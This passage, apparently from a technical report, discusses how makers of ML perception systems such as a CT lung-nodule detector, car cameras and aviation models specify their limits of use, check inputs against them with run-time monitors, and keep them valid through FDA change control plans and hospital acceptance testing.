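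*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures that de Gelder and colleagues introduced for automated driving. One is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover. For the nodule detector, this would be 28 of 32 combinations, or 87.5%. The other is the share of the recorded driving that fits the catalogue of scenarios. If 30% of a hospital's scans went through a trained denoising network, which none of the 32 combinations includes, at most 70% of its scans would fit. A low value on the second measure suggests that the list of conditions is incomplete, which the first measure cannot show.

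Neither measure determines how much coverage is enough. European aviation guidance calls for complete and representative data but doesn't specify how to quantify either property, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). Software can enforce a number once someone has chosen it. In a worked example in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a validation tool rejects a dataset of 11,000 images because only 9,500 have annotations and 10,000 are required. Reviewers still have to judge whether 10,000 images are enough to represent the ODD.

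When the maker finds a gap, it can collect more data, narrow the limit or argue that the gap is harmless. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) compares the ODD that developers defined with the one they recorded, and uses the differences to plan further recordings. AMLAS allows some gaps if the developer justifies them, since nobody can reasonably film small children running in front of fast cars. An exception for the missing Canon images is harder to justify, because a technologist could produce them. Until then, the maker should restrict use with Canon scanners to soft kernels.

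The resulting specification could look like this. All values are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Permitted range | How to establish it | Test data to collect | Gap and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 50 to 80, in lung cancer screening | Screening record | Both sexes and all ages, from at least two hospitals per scanner maker | Few patients over 75: report their results separately |
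| Nodules | Solid or part-solid, 4 to 30 mm | Three radiologists, with adjudication, on 1.0 mm soft-kernel images | 260 per scanner maker, at least half under 8 mm | Hazy nodules without a solid core: no claim |
| Scanner maker | Canon, GE, Philips, Siemens | DICOM header | Equal numbers of nodules from each | Other makers: excluded |
| Tube voltage | 100 to 120 kV | DICOM header | Scans at both ends of the range | None |
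| Dose | Scanner output of 1 to 3 mGy | Scanner's dose report | At least 60 nodules per maker below 1.5 mGy | Margin of error of about 10 points at low dose: state it |
| Reconstruction | Filtered back projection or iterative | Hospital's written protocol | Both versions of every scan | Trained reconstruction: excluded |
| Kernel | Soft or medium | List of codes, checked against measured sharpness | Both versions of every scan | No Canon scans with a medium kernel: Canon soft only |
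| Slice thickness | 1.0 to 2.5 mm | DICOM header | Both ends for every scan, with a sample at 1.5 mm | Thicker slices: excluded |
| Slice spacing | No greater than the thickness | Slice positions in the file | Nodules in ordinary, unselected positions | None |
| Later processing | No resampling or lossy compression | Hospital's written protocol | Files sent by the route used in daily work | Header may not reveal earlier resampling: check at installation |

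Such a specification is a small part of a complete AMLAS safety case, which has 34 documents, datasets and other artefacts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents all of them for an emergency braking system that uses a camera and radar to detect pedestrians. One requirement is that the system miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The developers tested it only in simulation and warn against using it in a real vehicle. The project shows that a team can complete the method, but by using a simulator, this team avoided much of the work of finding out how real cameras produced their images.

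### Conditions missing from the list

A maker can meet its whole specification even when the specification omits a condition that matters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) provides terms for this problem. It describes an ODD by its parameters and the data that fall inside or outside it, whereas carmakers usually start from driving scenarios. The parameters include brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors, so acquisition conditions fit naturally in the ODD.

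They also give each layer of a product its own ODD. In their example, a component for aircraft take-off must work at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and at speeds up to Mach 0.4. Because there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level, the designers restrict the model to altitudes at or above it, and the rest of the component must handle lower airports. The nodule software could similarly accept any chest scan but pass only slices of 1.0 to 2.5 mm to the model.

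Kaakai and colleagues sort the data into six categories, which also work for CT.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the nodule detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data well inside the ODD | 1.5 mm slices, soft kernel, 2 mGy |
| Edge case | One parameter at the end of its range | 2.5 mm slices, otherwise ordinary |
| Corner case | Several parameters at the ends of their ranges | 2.5 mm slices at 1 mGy |
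| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | 5 mm slices |
| Inlier | Data that appear to be inside because of a handling error | 5 mm slices that an archive has resampled to 1 mm |
| Novelty | Data inside the listed ranges that a missing parameter would have excluded | Sharp-kernel scan, if the list omits the kernel |

Novelty is the most difficult category. In the aviation example, the ODD lists altitude and speed but not air temperature. On a warm day, the model receives a combination of altitude and speed that looks ordinary and gives a response suited to cooler air. Kaakai and colleagues note that checks during operation may not detect such data. If engineers knew which feature to check, they would already have included it in the ODD.

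Checking whether the output is plausible sometimes helps, but a scan with no marked nodules is a plausible result, so the maker has to find the missing parameter during development. The SMIRK team had reviewers inspect the requirements independently and estimated from the results how many problems remained, a technique that could help here. If one expert lists ten relevant conditions and another lists eight, with four in common, a simple estimate of the total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The experts have found 14 between them, so about six are missing. The estimate is too low if some conditions are hard for everyone to think of, as the reconstruction kernel might be for software engineers.

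The categories come from an industry committee's discussions, not from an experiment. They help a maker explain why a failure occurred and decide whether to change the data, the limits or the software around the model, but they don't identify the missing parameter.

### Inferring the limits from data already collected

A company with years of recordings but no complete ODD could instead derive one from them. In the method that Christensen and colleagues published in January 2026, each record, called an anchor, has an affinity of 1 for its own combination of conditions. The affinity falls with distance from those conditions, and it falls faster around an isolated anchor, so a single unusual record adds little to the domain.

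The software then combines the affinities α₁, α₂ and so on at any new point:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × …

Three nearby anchors with affinities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined affinity of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, the new point counts as inside the domain, although no single anchor would have been enough. If the company has examples that it knows are outside the domain, the software shrinks the reach of nearby anchors until those examples have a low affinity.

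Christensen and colleagues tested the method first on invented domains with known boundaries, then on 622,110 records of situations from an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a known ODD. In the October 2026 revision, almost every point that the method accepted was inside the true domain, but it accepted only 63% of that domain because the records did not cover the rest. They also removed the records of aircraft that were close in altitude and seconds from their closest approach. A simple outline around the remaining records would have included 54.7% of the test points in this gap, while the new method included 4.2%.

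The revision also showed that, with the original settings, the domain spread further beyond its true boundary as the number of anchors grew, because many tiny affinities add up. A hundred distant anchors with an affinity of 0.01 each give a combined affinity of 0.63. Adjusting the reach to the typical distance between anchors largely solved this in two dimensions. But in an artificial test with five dimensions, the method still accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain at a threshold of 0.5. The nodule specification has more than five conditions, so its maker would need a much stricter threshold and a way to check it.

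Applying this approach to medical images assumes that the records are correct, include every relevant condition and come from situations in which the product is meant to work. The revised method can set its threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most 5%, for example, of future valid cases, but only if those cases resemble the held-out records. Setting the threshold this way doesn't limit how many invalid cases the method accepts. The method also treats differences between category codes as distances. If a company numbered Canon, GE, Philips and Siemens from 1 to 4, Canon would count as closer to GE than to Siemens for no physical reason.

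Writing the limits first forces a maker to notice missing data. If the Canon hospital delivered only soft-kernel images, the written specification would show that Canon images with medium kernels were missing, while a domain derived from the data would leave them out as if someone had decided to exclude them. But experts can overlook conditions or combinations that the recordings contain. A maker gets the most from both writing the limits and deriving them from the data, then investigating the differences. Christensen and colleagues suggest such a comparison to help experts focus their review.

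### What developers say about assumptions and data

In practice, companies work in both directions. Of the 13 people interviewed for the 2022 study by Heyn and colleagues, one described deriving the ODD from the intended uses, while another started with a provisional ODD and adjusted the ODD and the uses "back and forth" until they matched. Seven interviewees worked for two suppliers, four for three carmakers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. The interviews lasted about an hour each. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and kept the themes that a majority of a four-person focus group supported.

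Undocumented assumptions were one of these themes. Someone who later reads that a camera's exposure stays below 2 milliseconds can't tell whether an engineer measured this, a carmaker promised it or a colleague guessed. The person who writes a requirement often has no direct contact with the person who implements it, and the interviewees said there was often no way to check whether a change discovered during development was acceptable. They also said uncertainty about the real conditions leads developers to set overly cautious ODDs, so poor documentation can make a limit too narrow as well as too wide.

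The follow-up study, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), focused more directly on data. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed eight people from five companies and two academic researchers, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The companies worked in telecommunications, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and efficient deep learning. Heyn and colleagues identified 17 challenges in six groups: unexplained model decisions, missing conditions for run-time checks, missing guidelines for data selection, the computing cost of monitors, unclear design domains and unsuitable safety standards.

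Six of the ten interviewees said that a product's requirements are disconnected from its data because requirements on the data's variety and completeness are missing. One said that requiring images to contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Ranges and quotas in a data specification would settle such questions. The interviewees also reported that teams often select data by habit, and that the available data can determine the design domain. When that happens, teams are informally inferring limits from data, without a threshold or a test.

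One interviewee said a model was a black box to the buyer because the supplier did not want to reveal all the details. This is direct evidence that secrecy can obstruct a buyer, but one account isn't enough to tell how often it happens. Five interviewees found their safety standards unhelpful for machine learning, though this complaint is partly out of date because ISO/PAS 8800 appeared after the study. The same research group led both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

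### What a supplier would have to state

A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector might receive a data sheet reporting 0.93 accuracy on 20,000 images. To verify a limit of use, the carmaker would need the range of each acquisition condition, how the supplier measured that condition, and the results within that range. For example, the sheet could report that at exposures of 2 to 10 milliseconds, the detector found the pedestrian in 34 of 41 separate encounters, or 83% (95% confidence interval 68 to 93%). The carmaker could then see that the detector may perform worse on dull days, when exposures are longer, and that there is little evidence for those days.

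The contract should also specify the versions of the model and the image signal processor, the rules for leaving cases out of the test, and which statements are assumptions. The carmaker also has to tell the supplier about the windscreen, the camera's position and the permitted error in its angle, because the supplier can't choose suitable test images without this information. For the nodule detector, the specification table could serve as most of the data sheet if the maker added a result for each combination. The buyer also needs a way to repeat part of the test, such as a labelled sample or permission to run its own images through the model.

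Cost is a serious objection. Even with eight versions of each scan, the example specification needs 3,120 patients, about ten times as many as Fujifilm tested. But the cost of an additional condition depends on where in the acquisition chain it arises. Another kernel requires more reconstructions of the same scans, while another scanner maker requires about 780 more patients. A small company can reduce the cost by setting narrow limits of use, but fewer hospitals can then use its product.

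Suppliers may also object that the data sheet would reveal trade secrets. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding restrictive protection of intellectual property, but a buyer can verify a limit without seeing the model's weights or source code. The carmaker needs to know how noisy and sharp the images were and which processing version produced them, but not how the processing works. The objection is harder to answer for the results, because a table of weak spots would help competitors. The supplier could share the table under a confidentiality agreement or let an independent laboratory check it.

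If the supplier refuses even that, the buyer can test the product on its own labelled data. A large carmaker can afford this and can make disclosure a condition of the contract. A single hospital has less bargaining power and fewer radiologists to spare for labelling.

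## Checking each input against the limits during use

Even with a data specification, a hospital's archive may forward 5 mm slices to a nodule detector, or a lorry may spray mud on a car's camera. To catch such cases, a maker can add a run-time monitor, which flags inputs or situations outside the limits of use while the system is running. Some monitors read the file header, others assess image quality or similarity to the training data, and monitors in vehicles also track road and weather conditions. Each kind misses cases that another would catch.

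### Header checks and quality gates

A header check compares recorded settings with permitted values before the model runs. For the nodule detector, it would read the scanner maker, tube voltage, kernel code and slice thickness from the DICOM header. A car can similarly compare its camera's part number, image signal processor version and last calibration date with an approved list. The check is fast, gives the same result for the same input and can show the user which limit an input broke.

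The check fails when the record is wrong, vague or missing. A 5 mm scan that an archive has resampled to 1 mm would pass, as would either of Soliman's identically labelled reconstructions. The maker also has to decide whether to accept scans with empty fields. If the software rejects every scan without a kernel code, hospitals whose archives drop that field can't use the product, but if it accepts them, the check no longer covers the kernel.

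An image-quality gate measures properties of the image such as blur, brightness or how much of the retina is visible, often with a small trained model, and rejects images that score below a threshold. It needs no records, but developers usually base it on what people find readable, which may differ from what the main model can handle. A sharp-kernel CT image would probably pass because radiologists read such images routinely, yet AVIEW assigned the wrong type to most nodules on them. A low-dose scan smoothed by a denoising network could pass too.

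### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A statistical monitor learns what ordinary inputs look like and scores each new input by how unusual it is. Some monitors compute the score from the image, others from the main model's internal values or outputs. The maker doesn't have to list the possible faults in advance, but the monitor can only detect differences that affect its score.

*Projected Energy Matching for Generative 3D Priors* (2026) describes a network that scores whole CT volumes. In one test, the researchers reconstructed the same scans from fewer X-ray views, which adds artefacts without changing the anatomy. With 200 of the original 600 views, the AUROC for telling the altered scans from the originals was still above 0.9.

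If scores for ordinary and altered scans follow normal curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 that falsely flags 5% of ordinary scans catches only 57% of altered ones. Catching 95% at the same false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.99. Soliman's pixel features, which had an AUROC of 0.95 on patient scans, would catch about 75% at that rate.

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on smaller changes that occur in real hospitals. They used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer and trained networks to predict outcomes such as survival. For each of four settings (pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and tube current), they split the scans into two groups and trained on the larger one, such as scans with 2 mm slices. They then tested nine standard monitors on 100 scans from that group and 100 from the other, such as scans with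 2.5 mm slices.

The monitors' AUROC, averaged over the four settings, ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 across monitors and outcomes. Monitors that scored below 0.5 tended to rate familiar scans as more unusual than unfamiliar ones. A monitor that Zhao and colleagues designed for survival models reached only 0.56 to 0.59.

A header check would have separated the two groups perfectly, because Zhao and colleagues used header fields to form the groups and excluded scans with missing entries. They resampled all scans to a common resolution before the network processed them, which may have removed traces of pixel spacing and slice thickness.

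*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) offers a more general explanation. Monitors that rely on the main model's internal values or outputs test whether an input produces unusual values or low confidence, not whether it resembles the training data. A network that predicts survival probably doesn't need to preserve information about the tube current, so a monitor that uses only the network's outputs may have nothing to detect.

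### Monitors of the operational design domain

An ODD monitor in a car tracks the car's map position and speed, the weather, the light level and the condition of the sensors, including faults such as a blocked lens or a camera that has moved. It compares each with its documented limit to determine whether the car is inside the ODD, near its edge or outside it.

The monitor can predict some breaches of the limits. The example car's ODD excludes tunnels, and if the map shows one 300 metres ahead, the car has 18 seconds to respond at 60 km/h. A splash of mud leaves almost no time to respond. The monitor fails if the map is out of date, no sensor measures a condition, or the ODD omits a condition that matters.

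Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested an operational design domain (ODD) monitor for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset had no weather or lighting records, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles. Blurring the images or adding noise did not change those values, so the monitor could not detect the degraded images.

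*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) bases the limits on the model's performance instead. The researchers learned readable rules for the conditions in which an object detector had worked reliably, then used the rules as a monitor. The operational design domain (ODD) then reflects what the detector can do, but only for conditions that someone recorded.

An interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that cars have little computing power to spare, so a monitor must use very little of it or run on a separate device.

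### Whether the flagged inputs are the ones the model gets wrong

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images. One was the position check, and another compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third flagged values from the model's last internal layer that were unlike those for its correct detections. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images under a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway.

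Together, the monitors caught 48% of the model's errors. They flagged 41% of all images, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Images that the model got right but the monitors rejected made up 31% of the test set. The model was wrong on 22% of the images that the position check flagged and 21% of those that the appearance check flagged, hardly more than the 20.2% for all images. The internal check did better, since the model was wrong on 38% of the images it flagged.

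The researchers then altered the images artificially. The table shows some of their results, along with the share of errors caught, which was calculated from their figures.

| Images | Model wrong | Errors caught by appearance check | Correct results it rejected, as share of all images | Errors caught by internal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Mild defocus | 25% | 30% | 27% | 22% |
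| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 67% | 27% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | 68% | 12% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 18% | 6% |

The appearance check rejected almost every noisy image, even when the noise was mild and the model was still right on about two-thirds of these images. But it let through 84% of the model's errors under medium frosted-glass blur. The internal check performed worst under severe noise, when monitoring mattered most. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle, so better ones may exist, but they conclude that such monitors still reject too many inputs for safety-critical systems.

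Zhao and colleagues also found little connection between how easily a monitor detects a change and how much harm the change does. Changing the exposure time lowered the networks' score for ranking patients by their risk of distant cancer spread from 0.89 to 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, while a different slice thickness lowered the score for overall survival only from 0.658 to 0.657. Across all 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the drop in score had a correlation of 0.26 and a rank correlation of 0.05 with the AUROC of their own monitor.

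Other work supports this. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for detecting unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting a model's errors. A model can also fail on familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network that never learned one traffic sign because of how its developers configured the training.

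Flagging an input outside the tested range can be justified even when the model is right, because the maker has no evidence for such inputs. But counting the out-of-range inputs a monitor catches doesn't show that it prevents errors, so the maker also needs to measure how many errors the monitor prevents.

### 680 flags for 200 scans

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 scans to the nodule detector, and 2% of them lie outside the tested range. The monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 190 of the 200 out-of-range scans and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only 28% of its 680 flags are correct. It misses the other ten out-of-range scans.

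At a hospital where 40% of the scans are out of range, the same monitor raises 4,100 flags, and 93% of them are right. The maker therefore can't say how far to trust a flag without knowing how common out-of-range scans are at each hospital. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 1.9% for half of the flags at the first hospital to be right. If the rate stayed at 5% and that hospital used the weaker monitor, which catches 57% of out-of-range scans, 19% of the flags would be right. Staff who learn that most flags are false may start to ignore them.

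In a car with a camera running at 30 frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate per frame means an average of 1.5 false flags per second. Developers can require a flag to persist for, say, ten frames in a row before the system responds. This takes a third of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Successive frames also look alike, so a false flag on one is likely to recur on the next, and the requirement removes fewer false flags than it would if frames were independent.

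### Withholding a result or stopping a car

A medical device can respond to a flag by withholding its output and leaving the case to a clinician. For the nodule detector this does fairly little harm, because a radiologist reads the scan anyway and loses only the software's help. The software must make clear that it has withheld a result, though, because the radiologist could otherwise take the lack of marks to mean that it found no nodules.

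A moving car still needs steering commands when the monitor finds an input outside the limits. It can move to a minimal risk condition or continue with reduced functions, as *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) notes. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which the example car detects pedestrians to 25 metres. The car needs 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h but only about 10 metres from 30 km/h, so it could slow down and continue. The maker would need evidence that the detector is reliable at 25 metres in such fog, so the reduced mode needs its own tested range of conditions.

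*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which safety after a fault also depended on when and how the car stopped. A false alarm that makes a car stop in a motorway lane creates a hazard. A carmaker therefore can't simply choose the most sensitive monitor, whereas the maker of the nodule detector can accept more false alarms.

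Two practitioners interviewed by Heyn and colleagues saw problems with relying on monitors alone. One said that passing detections through a second check improves safety but lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. The other complained that companies shift responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when safety should come from both together.

### Rejected photographs in eye clinics

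Withholding a result is a bigger problem when no specialist is present. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs away to be read, which could take 10 weeks. In 11 clinics, Google installed a system that could in principle grade a photograph in less than 10 minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used it.

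The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, and nurses lost time retaking pictures, sometimes of eyes they believed to be healthy. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* later reported rejection rates of 8 to 39% in Thailand.

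According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the company changed the study protocol so that specialists would review rejected images instead of clinics automatically referring the patients. In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system performed about as well as retinal specialists, but 31.5% of the 7,651 patients still received a referral because of disease, an unreadable image or poor eyesight.

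Later evidence from India shows that the problem persisted. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined one photograph from each of 4,537 patients whom Google's system had screened between 2019 and 2023. The system rejected 947 photographs (20.9%) as unreadable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 596 (13.1%), so people could grade at least 351 of the photographs that the system rejected. The system found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674 patients, so more patients had a reason for referral because of a rejected photograph than because of a retinopathy grade.

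The system couldn't grade 32.5% of the patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger ones, possibly because older people more often have cataracts and pupils that don't widen fully. Someone reading a limit of use such as "adults with diabetes" would not learn that about a third of older patients get no result.

Brant and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, explain that the company set the gate strictly to protect the grading model's accuracy. On photographs that passed, the system graded 97.0% of severe cases as severe. It graded the rest as moderate, so it still referred them. A strict gate can raise the published accuracy while leaving more patients without a result, so a maker should report the rejection rate next to the accuracy.

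A gate can also be too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues tested another company's system at a health centre in Punjab. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software rejected only 4 and passed the other 46 to the grading model. Rejection rates vary in other studies too. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that systems in several studies rejected 3 to 24% of images, and that in another study the software rejected 36% and the ophthalmologist 16%.

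Referral doesn't guarantee an examination either. Of 64 people whom the Punjab centre referred for suspected disease, only 9 are known to have seen an ophthalmologist, and the researchers could reach only 28 by phone. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Patients referred only because their photograph was blurred may be even less likely to go.

### Setting a threshold

A monitor's threshold determines how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses out-of-range inputs, but these errors are undefined until the maker has documented which inputs are in range. Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed reported that it was difficult to define metrics and boundaries for monitors.

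Suppose the maker tested the nodule detector at doses of 1 to 3 mGy, and image noise rises from 20 HU at 3 mGy to about 35 HU at 1 mGy. A monitor that estimates noise from the image might have a typical error of 3 HU. With a threshold of 35 HU, it would reject nearly half of the scans taken at exactly 1 mGy. Raising the threshold to 40 HU reduces that to about 4%, and the monitor still rejects 94% of scans at 0.6 mGy, where the noise is about 45 HU. But 88% of scans at 0.9 mGy would pass, so the maker should also test the detector slightly below the permitted dose. Without the documented dose range, the maker would have no reason to choose 40 HU over 30 or 60.

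A monitor that learns from the training data also needs the range, because those data may include inputs outside the limits. Of the 12,212 training images available to Dario and colleagues, only 7,868 (64%) lay inside their operational design domain (ODD). They removed the rest before training the model and fitting the monitors. Without a written ODD, they would have had no basis for removing those images, and the monitors would have learned to treat them as normal.

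Christensen and colleagues exclude neural-network monitors from their method for deriving an ODD from data. Such a monitor is itself a learned component, so its maker would have to train it, show that it is safe and document an ODD for it too.

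## Keeping the limits valid when sites, equipment or software change

A run-time monitor compares each input with limits verified earlier. Those limits can become invalid even if the model stays the same. A hospital may buy a new scanner, accept a software upgrade for an old one, or lower the dose in its screening protocol. A camera supplier may replace a sensor or retune the image signal processor (ISP), and a robotaxi company may start driving in another city.

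Some of these changes break a written limit. If a nodule detector's manual lists four scanner makers, anyone who reads it can see that a scanner from a fifth maker is outside the limits. Other changes are harder to spot because every written condition is still met. Suppose the manual lists only makers and slice thickness, and an upgrade switches on a trained denoising network in a Siemens scanner that produces 1 mm slices. The scanner still meets both conditions, but its images may now be outside the tested range, and the hospital would find no instruction in the manual to test the detector again.

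### What the FDA can approve in advance

A US manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for specified changes when the FDA authorises the device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends what to put in such a plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts, decision steps and six example products in this edition as in the 2024 one.

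The plan starts with a description of modifications, a short list of specific changes that the company can test. For each change, the company states whether software or people will carry it out, how often, and whether every customer will get the same version. In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks set in advance, release the update and inform users. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

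Permitted changes must stay within the device's intended use. They can include better performance from new data of the same kind, use in a subgroup of the original patients, and new sources of the same kind of input, such as another make or model of imaging system.

If a change is on the list and the company follows the protocol, it records the change in its quality system and releases the update without a new submission. A change that is not on the list falls under the ordinary rules. If the change is on the list but the company departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. In one FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answers), so the plan no longer covers the update. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a submission. The guidance is only advice, but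 if a company deviated from an authorised plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and therefore illegal to sell.

The company should compare each update with both the latest version and the original device. Without the comparison with the original, five updates that each lost an acceptable 2 percentage points could together lower a detection rate from 78% to 68%. If an update misses a pass mark because of something in the plan, the company must record the failure and not release the update.

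### Adding a fifth CT manufacturer

Two of the FDA's examples resemble the nodule detector's situation. One is software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Its maker may add new X-ray machines if performance on them is statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones. The other analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its maker may add any smartphone whose camera meets minimum specifications. Adding a thermographic camera, which records heat, would need a new submission because the plan did not include that technology.

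Suppose the maker of the nodule detector wants to add the Chinese manufacturer United Imaging to the four in the example specification. The description of modifications would name the new manufacturer and keep the specification's other limits. The protocol would require scans from several hospitals, labelled by the same method as before. It would also require measuring the sharpness of United Imaging's named kernels to determine which fall within the permitted range.

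The number of patients needed depends largely on the margin, which is how much worse the detector can do on the new scanners and still pass. Say the detector found 78% of 1,040 nodules on the original four manufacturers' scans, and the company wants to show with 95% confidence that it does no more than 5 points worse on the new scanners. To have an 80% chance of passing if there is really no difference, the company needs about 720 nodules, or 2,160 patients if one in three has a nodule. With a margin of 10 points, it needs about 120 nodules from 360 patients. The FDA's examples don't specify a margin, so the company has to propose one and persuade the reviewers to accept it. Finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the detector works as well on the new scanners, since a test on a few dozen nodules could miss a large drop.

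If the detector passes, the company updates the labelling, tells its users and starts accepting the new scans. This can be more complicated if the indications for use mention scanners. Fujifilm lists scanner makers outside its indications, while the indications for Coreline Soft's AVIEW recommend a specific scanner family. The FDA considers most changes to the indications too hard to judge in advance, though it may accept one that adds a compatible device. According to RAPS, Paulsen, an FDA official, said the agency had authorised at least a handful of changes of this general type, including additional compatible devices.

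The plan covers only changes made by the detector's maker. It doesn't allow a hospital to connect a United Imaging scanner before the detector's maker has finished its tests, and it doesn't cover a Siemens upgrade. The protocol can name data drift as a trigger for retraining, but the detector's maker first has to find out that the data have changed. A scanner maker could have its own authorised plan for a trained reconstruction network, under which it would notify the scanner's users. Both companies could then follow their plans and still produce a combination that nobody has tested.

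### Acceptance tests at each hospital

Hospitals are best placed to notice such combinations. In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter (professional guidance for radiology departments) for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It recommends testing each AI product on local data before relying on it and monitoring it afterwards.

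Under the text that the ACR put to its council, local test images should come from a variety of scanner makers, models and protocols, and should vary in quality. Where relevant, they should include very-low-dose scans and scans that another AI product has already processed. The department agrees on its measures of acceptable performance before the test, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result. It also keeps an inventory of its AI products, with the version, the test results, the rules for routing scans to each product and the scope of any change control plan.

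Medical physicists can assess how a new protocol or new hardware affects an AI product and help define when to return to an earlier version. The department decides who may switch a product off. AI companies should warn customers before releasing a new version. The parameter does not cover AI used to acquire or reconstruct images, although it acknowledges that such tools can affect other AI products used later in the imaging process. It sets no minimum number of test scans, so a hospital could run a test too small to reveal a serious problem.

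Compliance is voluntary for now. Departments that follow these practices can earn a designation called ARCH-AI. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* cites a 2025 paper, according to which the ACR's council was expected to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027.

### Tracking results in a registry

The ACR also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares an AI product's results with radiologists' reports. A language model reads each de-identified report and extracts the finding, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the product and the radiologist agreed. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist checks them and language models make mistakes. Participating sites can compare their agreement rates with national figures and those of similar sites. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500,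 depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries.

Agreement between radiologists and the software is an imperfect measure of a nodule detector's accuracy. Radiologists see the software's marks when they read the scans, and if both miss a nodule, the registry counts the scan as agreement. When the ACR announced the practice parameter, its list of uses for Assess-AI included collapsed lungs, blood clots in the lungs and misplaced tubes, but not lung nodules.

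A registry could help because one hospital sees too few nodules to notice a moderate decline quickly. Suppose a hospital screens 60 people a month and finds 20 nodules, of which the detector normally marks 78%. Staff investigate if it misses nine or more in a month, which happens by chance in about 2% of months. If a scanner upgrade cuts the detection rate to 68%, the detector misses that many in only 16% of months, so staff would take about six months on average to start investigating. Thirty such hospitals with the same upgrade would together have 600 nodules a month, enough to make the drop obvious almost at once.

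In Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*, Allen of the ACR gives the example of portable X-ray units with built-in collapsed-lung detectors. If the registry tracks each unit separately, a hospital might see that the detector got worse on the one unit that had a software upgrade.

Assess-AI monitors imaging equipment, protocols and software versions as well as outputs, so it could link a decline to an upgrade that changes the recorded version. Soliman objects that a programme based on outputs and header fields can detect a decline but can't attribute it to a change in acquisition. This is too sweeping as a criticism of Assess-AI, but it applies if a technologist strengthens the iterative reconstruction and the header still reads "STANDARD". A hospital that also measured noise and sharpness in its images might notice that change within days,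 long before it had counted enough missed nodules to detect a decline.

### Repeating a test with altered scans

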